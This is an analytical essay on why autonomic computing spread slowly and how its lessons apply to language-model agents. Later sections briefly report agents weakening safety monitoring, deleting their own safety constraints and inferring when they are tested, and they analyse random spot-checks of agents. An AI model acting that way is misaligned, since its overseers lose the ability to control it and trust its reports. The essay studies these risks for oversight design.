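David Patterson of Berkeley had warned that benchmarks drive innovation and that practically all of them measured performance. Kephart thought Patterson had been right, and that this explained the neglect of self-healing, self-protection and self-configuration.

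A researcher who makes the online shop's pages load 10 per cent faster can demonstrate it with a standard workload, and a reviewer can compare the figure with earlier papers. But a self-healing score depends on which faults the researcher includes, so if two teams build managers that repair the shop's servers, their scores may not be comparable.

| Fault | Repaired by manager A | Repaired by manager B |
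|---|---|---|
| Crashed server | 95% | 80% |
| Full disk | 20% | 70% |
| Faulty software release | 10% | 60% |
| **All faults, if the mix is 80% crashes, 10% disks, 10% releases** | **79%** | **77%** |
| **All faults, if the mix is 40% crashes, 30% disks, 30% releases** | **47%** | **71%** |

Each team can choose a mix that favours its own manager. Until researchers agree on a mix, reviewers have no good way to tell whether a new manager is an advance, and students who need to publish are safer working on speed. Self-protection is even harder to score, because attackers change their methods once a defence works. Tests of human interaction cost more than tests with simulated web traffic because they need human participants.

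Some researchers tried to develop ways to evaluate autonomic systems. In 2004 and 2005, Aaron Brown and colleagues developed benchmarks for configuration and healing. McCann and Huebscher suggested measuring properties such as a system's robustness and whether it settles after a change. Kephart judged that this work had mostly stagnated after a promising start.

His charts show that benchmarks and self-healing research both stayed rare, but they don't establish that one caused the other. Few people worked on self-healing, so there were also few to build a benchmark for it. Performance tuning had other advantages. Kephart noted in 2005 that researchers had been trying to make databases, servers and storage manage themselves for decades before Horn's speech.

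IBM's publicity relied on its own count of the autonomic features in its products. Three years after the launch, eWeek reported 415 features in about 50 products. *Vendors Revive 'Autonomic' Debate* (Singer, 2005) reported more than 475 in over 75 products by April 2005. InformationWeek's *IBM Launches 'Next Wave' Of Autonomic Computing* reported more than 500 in over 100 products in November 2007. IBM's examples of self-managing features included a chip that protected a laptop's hard drive if someone dropped the laptop. Every such feature adds to the total, whether or not it reduces administrators' work.

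### What customers got

The early successes were real but narrow. eWeek reported that the appliance maker Whirlpool was saving $1 million a year, mainly because employees could reset their own passwords without calling the help desk. Whirlpool also wanted software that moved computing capacity to wherever demand was highest, but IBM's version worked only with applications that ran on WebSphere, another IBM product, and Whirlpool was waiting for it to support SAP software. The United States Tennis Association had such a system, which had taken five people two months to set up.

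Guy Lohman, who managed autonomic computing research at Almaden, told Singer in 2005 that his greatest fear was a customer saying, "you were talking about this four years ago. Where is your solution?" About a year later, Dave Bartlett of IBM told Computerworld that the technology was still not widespread and that the company had underestimated the time and effort it would take. He also reported successes, and the insurer Guardian Life said that IBM's tools, which put error logs from different products into one format and diagnosed faults, had cut the time needed to fix problems by 90 per cent.

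### Too broad, too little trusted, or too many vendors

One explanation for the slow progress is that the vision was too broad to build. It covered four aims, every layer of a company's computing and products from every vendor. Even its status was unclear. In *Autonomic Computing Research Challenges*, Kephart (2005) showed his audience descriptions from the web that called autonomic computing "not a product", "shipping now" and "years off". *Adopting Autonomic Computing Capabilities in Existing Large-Scale Systems* (Li, Chen and Hassan, 2018) reports that Dobson and colleagues reviewed the field's first decade in 2010 and concluded that the original vision remained unfulfilled and that researchers needed a comprehensive engineering approach. The vision's breadth doesn't explain why a single part, such as moving servers between applications, also spread slowly.

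Distrust is another possible cause. An IBM tutorial on self-managing databases (2004) included the advice "Earn the DBA's trust" and left the final decision to the DBA (database administrator). But it also gave complete automation as the longer-term goal, which probably added to the distrust. However, a survey of more than 150 IT professionals by the research firm EMA (2006) suggests that distrust was not the main obstacle.

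| | Executives | Technologists |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all familiar with autonomic computing | 28% | 42% |
| Already using at least one autonomic capability | 19% | 31% |
| Willing to use at least one in future | 85% | 81% |

Respondents gave the last two answers after EMA had defined the term. The survey suggests that many companies had never got as far as deciding whether to trust self-managing software. It doesn't show that they would have let software reconfigure their servers, because a company willing to use "at least one" capability might have accepted only something as minor as password resets.

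The lack of shared standards is a better explanation. Kephart wrote in 2005 that the main new research challenge in autonomic computing was getting components to work together. A company with three products from different vendors has three pairs that might need to exchange information, while a company with 12 has 66. Each vendor had to do extra work to support common formats, but most of the benefit depended on its competitors doing the same. Hewlett-Packard and Microsoft ran their own programmes, Adaptive Enterprise and Dynamic Systems. Bartlett said IBM had learned how much collaboration on standards the change would require.

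Companies also had systems that weren't designed to manage themselves. *Retrofitting Autonomic Capabilities onto Legacy Systems* pointed out that most research offered designs for new software, while real organizations ran old products from many vendors. Li, Chen and Hassan worked with BlackBerry to add self-tuning to an existing business system with millions of lines of code. Even experienced developers didn't clearly understand how the system's settings affected performance, because they could change the settings only when the software started. They were also busy with customers' requests and had little time to help. The project succeeded with changes to only a few hundred lines of the original code, but the researchers first had to study the system's behaviour from scratch.

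Customers shared some of the responsibility. Network Computing's *Special Report* (2006) accused the industry of solving tactical problems and putting off the hard work, but it also argued that many companies were not ready for automation. It said those still reacting to one emergency after another would gain more from basic monitoring. The report told buyers to consider what they would do if the department that ran the help-desk software refused to let them connect it.

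That last problem is partly about accountability. If an autonomic manager bought from IBM restarts the wrong server, the customer's own staff have to answer for the outage, although they didn't write the software and may not be able to correct it. The evidence that this held back sales is weaker than the evidence about standards, because companies rarely record concerns about accountability as a reason not to buy.

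### Uniform servers and simpler managers

Cloud companies avoided many of these difficulties by making their data centres more uniform. Kephart observed in 2011 that Google, Amazon and Facebook could "get away with" highly standardized environments, and that as companies moved their computing to the cloud, fewer would manage it themselves. With much less variety to handle, the cloud companies could use simpler software than the autonomic managers IBM had wanted, which had to work across many different products.

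Uniformity helps most with repairs. If all ten of the shop's servers are copies of one template and keep no data of their own, a manager can delete a broken server and start another. When each server has its own mix of software and years of manual changes, the manager has to diagnose the fault and fix it without disturbing the rest. Patterson and Armando Fox had promoted a similar approach called recovery-oriented computing. They accepted that faults would always happen and designed systems to restart quickly, so that an occasional mistaken restart did little harm. A ten-second restart is worth trying before a ten-minute diagnosis, even if the restart is usually unnecessary.

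Kubernetes, which Google released in 2014, is now a standard way to run software in the cloud. Its users describe the state they want, such as ten copies of a program, and small programs called controllers repeatedly compare this with the actual state and correct any difference. In IBM's terms, the description is a goal policy. The Kubernetes documentation compares a controller to a thermostat. One controller, the Horizontal Pod Autoscaler, sets the number of copies with this rule:

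`new number = current number × (current reading ÷ target reading), rounded up`

Suppose the shop's target is 100 requests a second for each server. If ten servers receive 1,500 requests a second, each handles 150, so the controller calculates that it needs 10 × 150 ÷ 100 = 15 servers. By default, it has a dead band that ignores differences of up to 10 per cent from the target. It also has a default equivalent of a cooling-off period, basing any reduction on the highest number of servers it has calculated in the last five minutes. Users also set a maximum. The controller does the autonomic manager's sale-day job, but it has no stage for diagnosing why the servers are busy.

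Replacing a failed program doesn't reveal why it failed. If a bug keeps crashing a program, Kubernetes keeps restarting it, waiting longer between attempts, up to five minutes by default, until somebody fixes the bug. Self-healing as Kephart and Chess described it also included diagnosing the problem and reporting it to the developer, but the part that became routine was automatic replacement, which requires neither.

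Google approached accountability through site reliability engineering, in which the engineers who run a service also write its automation. According to Google's book on the subject, these teams should spend no more than half their time on operational work, such as answering alerts and making manual changes. Applying that cap requires measuring how much work the systems still create for people, which IBM's count of features did not do. Teams also agree on how much a service may fail. A target of 99.9 per cent availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days, and a team that has used up those minutes normally stops releasing new features until the service is reliable again.

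Later systems with similar designs may not descend from autonomic computing, so they don't prove that it succeeded under other names. Kubernetes grew out of Borg, which Google had begun to develop for its own data centres at about the time IBM was promoting autonomic computing. The two groups clearly knew of each other's work. Joseph Hellerstein, who had applied control theory to servers at IBM, was at Google by 2011, and John Wilkes, who worked on Borg, sat on the ICAC steering committee. But both groups could also have borrowed the feedback loop from much older control engineering.

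The cloud companies' success supports the explanation based on standards, because automation spread once the environment became uniform. But these companies also owned both the servers and the software that managed them, so it was clear who was responsible when something went wrong. It is therefore unclear from their example whether uniformity or clear responsibility mattered more. Uniformity also lets one mistake reach everything. Google's software could erase disks around the world within minutes partly because the same procedure worked on all the machines.

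### The researchers who carried on

The research community outlasted IBM's campaign. Garlan (2013) recalled in *A 10-year perspective on software engineering self-adaptive systems* that a 2002 workshop on self-healing systems "eventually morphed" into SEAMS, a conference on self-adaptive and self-managing software. ICAC still received 73 submissions to its main track in 2013 and accepted 16 as full papers, according to USENIX (2013). In 2020 it merged with a conference on self-organizing systems to form ACSOS.

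Software engineers now use the term "self-adaptive" more often than "autonomic." In his textbook, Weyns treats autonomic computing as the first of seven waves of research, followed by work on subjects such as software architecture, guarantees under uncertainty, control theory and machine learning. Twenty years after Horn's speech, he lists the need for evidence of self-adaptation's value among the field's open challenges.

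Some of that evidence has to come from industry, where people use the methods without using the field's terms. For *Self-Adaptation in Industry* (2022), Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues invited 355 practitioners to take a survey and received 184 valid responses. They began the questionnaire by explaining self-adaptation because engineers might not know the term. The paper cites automatic scaling in the cloud as a typical example. The researchers found participants through their own contacts, so the survey is a better guide to how engineers use self-adaptation than to how many do.

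Kephart later rejected part of his own approach. In the abstract of a 2021 keynote, *Viewing Autonomic Computing through the Lens of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, he said he would criticise the use of utility functions as "fundamentally flawed" and explain how AI agents could solve the problem. These agents would talk with people, follow their gestures and expressions, and help them analyse data and make decisions. This solution suggests that the flaw was in how people conveyed their goals to the system, which he had listed as unfinished work ten years earlier.

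Others have since turned to language models. Pandey and colleagues, for example, put one inside the control loop. Parashar (2025), in *Autonomic Computing Rebooted*, called for a revival of the field to manage computing that now stretches from sensors to supercomputers. He expects AI systems that learn from experience to replace static rules, but warns that these systems will also have AI's problems with trust, explanation and accountability. For emergencies such as natural disasters, he wants systems to aim for results "good enough" to support a decision in time, instead of the best possible performance.

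Interest in the people around these systems has also returned. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) reviews work on systems that explain their own behaviour, which IBM's Almaden researchers had called for in 2003. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026) argues that companies will not widely adopt language models for managing clouds until researchers can verify, explain and audit what the models do. It calls for testing the models in standard, realistic simulations of cloud systems, which is close to what Patterson had asked for.

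### Do agent benchmarks repeat the imbalance?

Researchers now measure several of the properties that autonomic computing neglected. For self-healing, they can use ITBench, a set of realistic IT problems for AI agents that IBM researchers released in February 2025. The best agents at the time resolved 13.8 per cent of the site reliability scenarios and 25.2 per cent of the security compliance ones. Current models are far more capable, but ITBench gave developers a common score to improve, and SREGym followed in 2026. For self-protection, researchers can compare defences on AgentDojo, as Shi and colleagues did with Progent. Gray Swan's tracker compares how often models cheat. Paliskara and colleagues built scenarios in which agents share resources, a counterpart to the interacting loops of autonomic computing.

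These tests still have some gaps. Developers who compete only on the share of faults repaired have little reason to make their agents better at undoing failed repairs, just as IBM's contemporaries had little reason to work on self-healing when the benchmarks measured speed.

The old imbalance is clearest in research on human oversight. There are good experiments, such as the one in which Anthropic showed testers a dangerous command, but no standard test compares how well people can understand and stop different developers' agents. Cost is probably a large part of the reason. Gray Swan can rerun its scenarios on a computer when a new model comes out, but Anthropic would need to recruit more than a thousand new people, because the earlier testers would now be looking for the dangerous command.

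## How far the comparison with language-model agents holds

Applying the findings of autonomic computing to AI agents relies on an analogy with two premises. The first is that autonomic systems and AI agents share three features: people delegate goals to them, they work in loops where the result of one action affects the next, and the people responsible for them have little attention to spare. The second is that these features caused the problems of autonomic computing. If both are true, people who use AI agents should expect similar problems and could try similar remedies.

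The comparison holds better for problems than for remedies. Old readings can make a control loop overreact whether a formula or a language model chooses the next action. But a remedy may depend on a feature of the older system that the agent lacks. For example, a manager that rents servers can be made steadier by lowering its gain, which sets how strongly it responds to each reading. An agent repairing a checkout page has no such setting.

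### Two fields with nearly the same definition

Kephart and Chess wrote in 2003 that autonomic systems would in effect be multi-agent systems, which are groups of interacting programs that each pursue goals. In *Agents and Service-Oriented Computing for Autonomic Computing*, Brazier, Kephart and colleagues (2009) found that the standard definition of an autonomic system strongly resembled that of a software agent, which acts flexibly and on its own within an environment to meet its design objectives.

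Brazier and colleagues concluded from an informal survey of papers that few ideas had passed between the two fields, despite their resemblance. One reason was that agent toolkits usually required developers to write their agents from scratch, while software companies wanted to upgrade products they already sold.

A similar dispute began in 2025, when researchers on multi-agent systems argued that developers of AI agents were repeating their work. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, objected that "agentic AI" was mostly a new label. He cited an IBM article about a smart home in which one system coordinates separate agents for the thermostat, the lights and the appliances. His field would call this a multi-agent system. He feared that newcomers would overlook decades of research and repeat its mistakes. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, listed ten concepts from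 that research. They judged that current AI agents lack or rarely use six of them, including negotiation, social norms and records of whom to trust, and have only weak forms of the other four. They admitted that their field had "failed to communicate" its results.

Abou Ali and Dornaika (2025), in *Agentic AI*, took the opposite view after reviewing 90 studies. They called the use of older models to describe language-model agents "conceptual retrofitting" and thought it created a false sense of continuity. A common older design stores an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions as separate data and reasons about them with explicit rules, whereas a language model generates its next step from the text it is given. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-agent Mark*, a position paper, instead argues that many of the newer systems use the vocabulary of multi-agent research but lack features such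 as autonomy and social interaction.

The two sides are mostly comparing different things. The first premise concerns what people ask of a system and how it acts, so it can be true even if the systems' internal workings have nothing in common. Those workings matter more for remedies. In an example from Dignum and Dignum, a conventional agent has to book a flight from Amsterdam to Paris. Because its goal is explicit, it can search every sensible route, find nothing and stop, instead of booking a flight through Rome. Engineers can inspect that stopping rule, but with a language model they have to put the rule in the prompt and hope the model follows it, or enforce it from outside the model.

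The first premise also fits some agents better than others. An agent that runs the shop's servers is clearly a managing system in Li and colleagues' sense, because it looks after software that does the users' work. An agent that books flights does the users' work itself, and it may take only a few steps. The findings about goals and human attention still apply to it, but those about oscillation matter less. An agent can also be the managed element, as in *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025), which applies the MAPE loop to improving AI agents.

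In May 2026 the comparison was still an open question at the field's main conference. Wooldridge (2026) asked in *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs* what lessons three decades of research held for the new agents. He gave one example of continuity, DeepMind's co-Scientist, and said its structure was exactly what researchers had envisaged decades earlier.

### Did the shared features cause the problems?

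Some of autonomic computing's difficulties did not come from the three features. For example, incompatible products from many vendors slowed its adoption, and we can infer little about AI agents from that.

The best evidence that the comparison holds for other problems is that they recur in systems with little else in common. Bainbridge described the inattentive operators of automated plants 18 years before IBM launched its programme, and Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands more than 20 years after the launch. The plants, the servers and the coding agent used very different technology, but in each case people had to watch for rare faults.

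Experiments that removed a suspected cause are even more convincing. IBM's power and performance managers stopped oscillating once they shared data on the processor's actual speed. Paliskara and colleagues' AI agents completed more shared orders correctly once software made them read their messages before checkout. In both cases, better information reduced the problem without changing the goals.

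AI agents also have four features that autonomic managers lacked or had only in limited form, and these affect the older findings differently.

### An open range of actions

Botti accepts that language models made agents much more capable. A conventional agent had a fixed library of plans, whereas a language model can take an arbitrary instruction, break it into steps and write code to carry them out. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) contrasts this breadth with the narrowness of earlier AI systems such as chess engines, which cannot drive cars. It adds that systems that can handle more varied situations are often less reliable.

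The shop's manager can choose any number of servers up to 20, so an engineer can examine every choice. An agent with ten tools can make five calls in 100,000 different sequences (10⁵), without counting the different inputs to each tool. The older finding that written policies leave things out therefore applies even more strongly to agents, because there are more actions to leave out. Remedies that check every option, such as the currency system's test of all 64 combinations of providers, are less useful for agents.

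Autonomic computing had already run into problems in open environments. Brazier and colleagues warned that a feedback loop designed for one data centre fails when it depends on an outside service it can't control. An AI agent that sends emails and buys things on the internet depends on such services much of the time.

Dignum and Dignum consider a wrong action worse than no action. If an agent can't proceed and asks its user, the user can solve the problem at once. But if it does the wrong thing, other agents may act on the result, and the user may notice only many steps later, when somebody has to work out which actions to undo. This is a good reason to stop before an action that is hard to reverse, but a weaker one for something like a draft.

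### Aims that come partly from training

Some of an autonomic component's goals also came from someone other than its current owner. Kephart and Chess expected designers to embed goals in components, alongside goals from administrators and from agreements with other components. Engineers could read and replace those goals, as IBM's researchers did in Unity while it was running, but a new prompt doesn't replace what an AI agent learned in training in the same way.

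In another example from Dignum and Dignum, a user asks an agent to book flights for a conference. The agent first chooses flights that fit the programme. The next time, it books a return flight on the last morning because that flight is on sale. The user never said that saving money mattered more than attending the last day. A more careful prompt would prevent this particular mistake, but the user would have to anticipate the problem.

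The older finding that goals are hard to specify therefore applies even more strongly to language-model agents, because the error can lie in the instruction or in the training. The wide differences between models in Gray Swan's tracker suggest that training matters a great deal. Better wording and better questions about preferences are less effective remedies here, since they correct only the instruction. A trained tendency is also harder to locate than the mistyped 110 in the shop's utility function, which an investigator could eventually find, because no single line contains it.

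Training can also help the owners, because it may supply the sense of acceptable behaviour that Kephart and Chess wanted as a fallback.

### Understanding what an instruction is for

Unlike the shop's autonomic manager, an AI agent would probably notice that a year-round clearance page is not a sale. It might also see that the ban on restarts exists to protect customers, and propose restarting the servers at a quiet hour. The older finding that a self-managing system will follow a badly stated goal literally therefore applies less strongly to AI agents.

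Dignum and Dignum argue that human norms can't be reduced to a list of constraints, because people also know when to break a norm. Most people accept that someone driving a woman in labour to hospital may speed. An agent without that judgement would need a written exception for every emergency.

But an agent that can make sensible exceptions can also make bad ones. Dignum and Dignum describe an agent that has to arrange a meeting with a particular person and, when that person is unavailable, books a meeting with someone else instead of trying another day. OpenAI's agents made a more serious error of this kind when they took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. The risk with AI agents is therefore less that they follow instructions too literally and more that they misinterpret them.

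This makes the older remedy of fixed limits more valuable. Owners can let an agent interpret most of its instructions while the database rejects any attempt to delete orders, however good the agent's reasons seem. The limit will occasionally block a sensible exception, so owners also need a way for a person to authorize one.

### Reasoning about supervisors

The shop's autonomic manager can mislead its administrator by accident, as it did when it hid a memory leak by renting servers all night. It does not model what the administrator knows or is likely to check, whereas an AI agent can, and an agent can also infer that it may be under test. This weakens the older verification methods more than any other difference does.

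The findings about human attention still apply to language-model agents. People become less careful after many harmless requests, whether or not the software can predict this. An agent that can predict this lapse may make the problem worse by timing or wording a request so that a tired user approves it, but the experiments on approval fatigue did not test this possibility.

Autonomic computing has few remedies here, because its designers mostly expected components to comply with their controls. Multi-agent research has more, because it also covered agents with competing interests. One is mechanism design, which means setting the rules of an interaction so that participants do best by acting as the designer wants. Dignum and Dignum give the example of agents choosing a meeting time. An agent could get its way by offering only its favourite time, so the rules require several options. It could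 also wait to see how the others vote, so the rules can hide all votes until the end.

The shop could similarly keep secret which of an agent's actions a person will check. If the person checks a random 5 per cent and recognizes every violation among them, an agent that breaks a rule 20 times has a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) of going undetected, and one that breaks it 60 times has a 5 per cent chance. Mechanism design also depends on knowing what participants want. That is harder to know for an agent whose aims come partly from training, so it is unclear whether the threat of a check would deter it.

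Dignum and Dignum consider the ability to model other agents' beliefs key to safety and cooperation, and rated it very rudimentary in AI agents at the time. AISI's later tests suggest that models are already good enough at it to make some tests harder to interpret. An agent can use this ability to work out what a colleague needs to know, but also what a supervisor will miss.

### How many of the lessons were forecasts?

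Another objection is that the older evidence may be weak even if the analogy holds. Engineers deployed few fully autonomic systems, so many supposed lessons are predictions. Kephart and Chess wrote mainly about what autonomic systems "will" do, and two years later Kephart still called the programme a "grand-challenge vision of the future". In 2009, Brazier and colleagues could point to only a few prototypes that used the autonomy of individual components.

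The objection is right about some lessons and wrong about others, so it helps to sort them by the kind of evidence behind them.

| Kind of evidence | Examples | What it supports for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Two energy-saving policies used more energy when combined; sharing one reading stopped two managers from swinging | Interference between separately sound systems is real, though small experiments don't show how common it is |
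| Field observation | Christine and Mike lost over an hour to a wrong belief about a database; Ryan rejected an automatic record that didn't match | People need to know a system's true state and sometimes have to correct it, though these people ran conventional systems |
| Forecast later borne out | Attackers would use "fraudulent persuasion"; small mistakes would spread through many components | The later cases, such as prompt injection and Google's erased disks, are now the main evidence |
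| Forecast still untested | Self-management would greatly reduce human error overall; business policy alone could govern a whole operation | A reason to run a test, but not to rely on the result |

The field observations are still useful despite their age because they are mostly about people. An error message can mislead an administrator as easily in 2026 as in 2004. The experiments are harder to apply to language-model agents, since a number measured on 17 servers may be irrelevant to a team of language models.

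Prompt injection shows that attackers can persuade AI agents, and it would show this even if Kephart and Chess had not predicted it. Their correct prediction gives some reason to take their other warnings seriously, but only if their failed predictions count too. They suggested that the boundary between managers and managed elements might disappear, which has mostly not happened in software that runs servers. They also expected components to negotiate with one another for services, but six years later Brazier and colleagues found that very few autonomic systems used the markets and auctions that multi-agent researchers had developed for this purpose.

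The same sorting is useful for new proposals. Goujon labels the main claims in his book as guaranteed by the design, argued by reasoning, set as a target or measured in practice. His targets include repairing faults in under a minute and cutting repetitive work by more than 75 per cent, and he labels none of his figures as measured in practice.

### Systems that govern themselves

Some engineers want to extend self-management to the rules themselves. In *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves* (Communications of the ACM), the engineer Rahul Chandel describes a platform he worked on, which sent two million messages a second across 47 markets, each with its own legal requirements. The software could adapt almost instantly, but every new algorithm needed weeks of legal and compliance review. Chandel proposes "autonomic governance", in which a system enforces policies on itself, corrects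 violations before they spread and adjusts its approach as risks change. People would still have logs, explanations and kill switches.

The proposal is strongest where human review is impossible in practice. Suppose the online shop receives 10,000 orders an hour during a sale and wants to check each for fraud. At one minute per order, it would need 167 reviewers. If software applied written rules and referred only the most doubtful 0.5 per cent, one person could review the resulting 50 orders an hour. Without the software, the shop would realistically leave nearly all the orders unchecked. Software also applies its rules as strictly at the end of a long night as at the start. Chandel reports that systems of this kind have processed billions in value more reliably than manual review, but gives no error rates.

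A reader objected in the comments that governance requires a separation of powers, and compared the idea to letting corporations write and enforce their own laws. Chandel replied that people would define the rules and the software would only follow them. He had in mind routine work such as fraud detection and regulatory notices, and said the software should stop and hand anything high-stakes to a person.

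That answer meets the objection if the software can't change its rules, but the original post also proposes that systems "adjust governance strategies" by themselves. Suppose the shop's owners let the fraud software set its own threshold for referring an order, with the goal of sending the reviewer no more than 50 an hour. A new kind of fraud then raises the number of doubtful orders to 150 an hour. The software raises its threshold so that the reviewer still receives 50, and it reports that it has met its goal, although 100 doubtful orders an hour go through without review.

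Here the specification error is one level higher, in the rule about referrals rather than the rule about orders. It is also harder to notice, because the faulty software selects what the reviewer sees. The owners could add another program to watch the threshold, but somebody would have to specify that program's goal too, and could get it wrong.

In *Autonomic computing with self-governed super-agents* (2010), Stathis argued that the MAPE-K loop provides self-management but not self-governance. A self-managing system acts under policies that others set. To make it self-governing, he added functions that judge whether a policy has been violated, revise or add rules, and generate new goals. In the shop, such a system might decide that the ban on restarts during sales had caused a security breach, repeal the ban and adopt a goal of never leaving a server unpatched. Chandel's reply describes self-management,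 while parts of the original post describe something closer to self-governance.

Stathis also proposed a separation of powers, in which different agents carry out work, settle conflicts, revise policies and set top-level goals. This could prevent one faulty agent from controlling everything. But if agents hold all these roles, the system can still drift away from what its owners want, even if each agent does its job. His position paper did not test this design, and he expected that assigning responsibility within such a group would be difficult.

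*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that, in early experiments with agents that could rewrite their own code, some deleted their safety constraints to run faster. The guide mentions this only briefly, so it is weak evidence of how often agents do this. But the cause is easy to understand, because the constraints slowed the work and the agents had permission to remove them. The guide calls for constraints at a higher level that the agent can't modify.

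Governance can run at machine speed without that permission. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) organizes robot governance as a MAPE-K loop, in which one component watches what a robot does, another checks it against policy, and a third plans and carries out the recovery. According to earlier research the paper cites, engineers have verified robots' low-level controllers but left the supervisory layers above them largely unverified. Moving more decisions into those layers would therefore mean relying on software that has been verified less.

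In Goujon's design, agents cannot authorize actions even as a group. Their agreement is only a proposal, which still has to pass the policy engine. He expects engineers to spend less time dealing with faults and more time writing the engine's rules. That answers the objection about who governs, but it brings back Bainbridge's problem, because the engineers will be writing rules for situations they seldom handle themselves.
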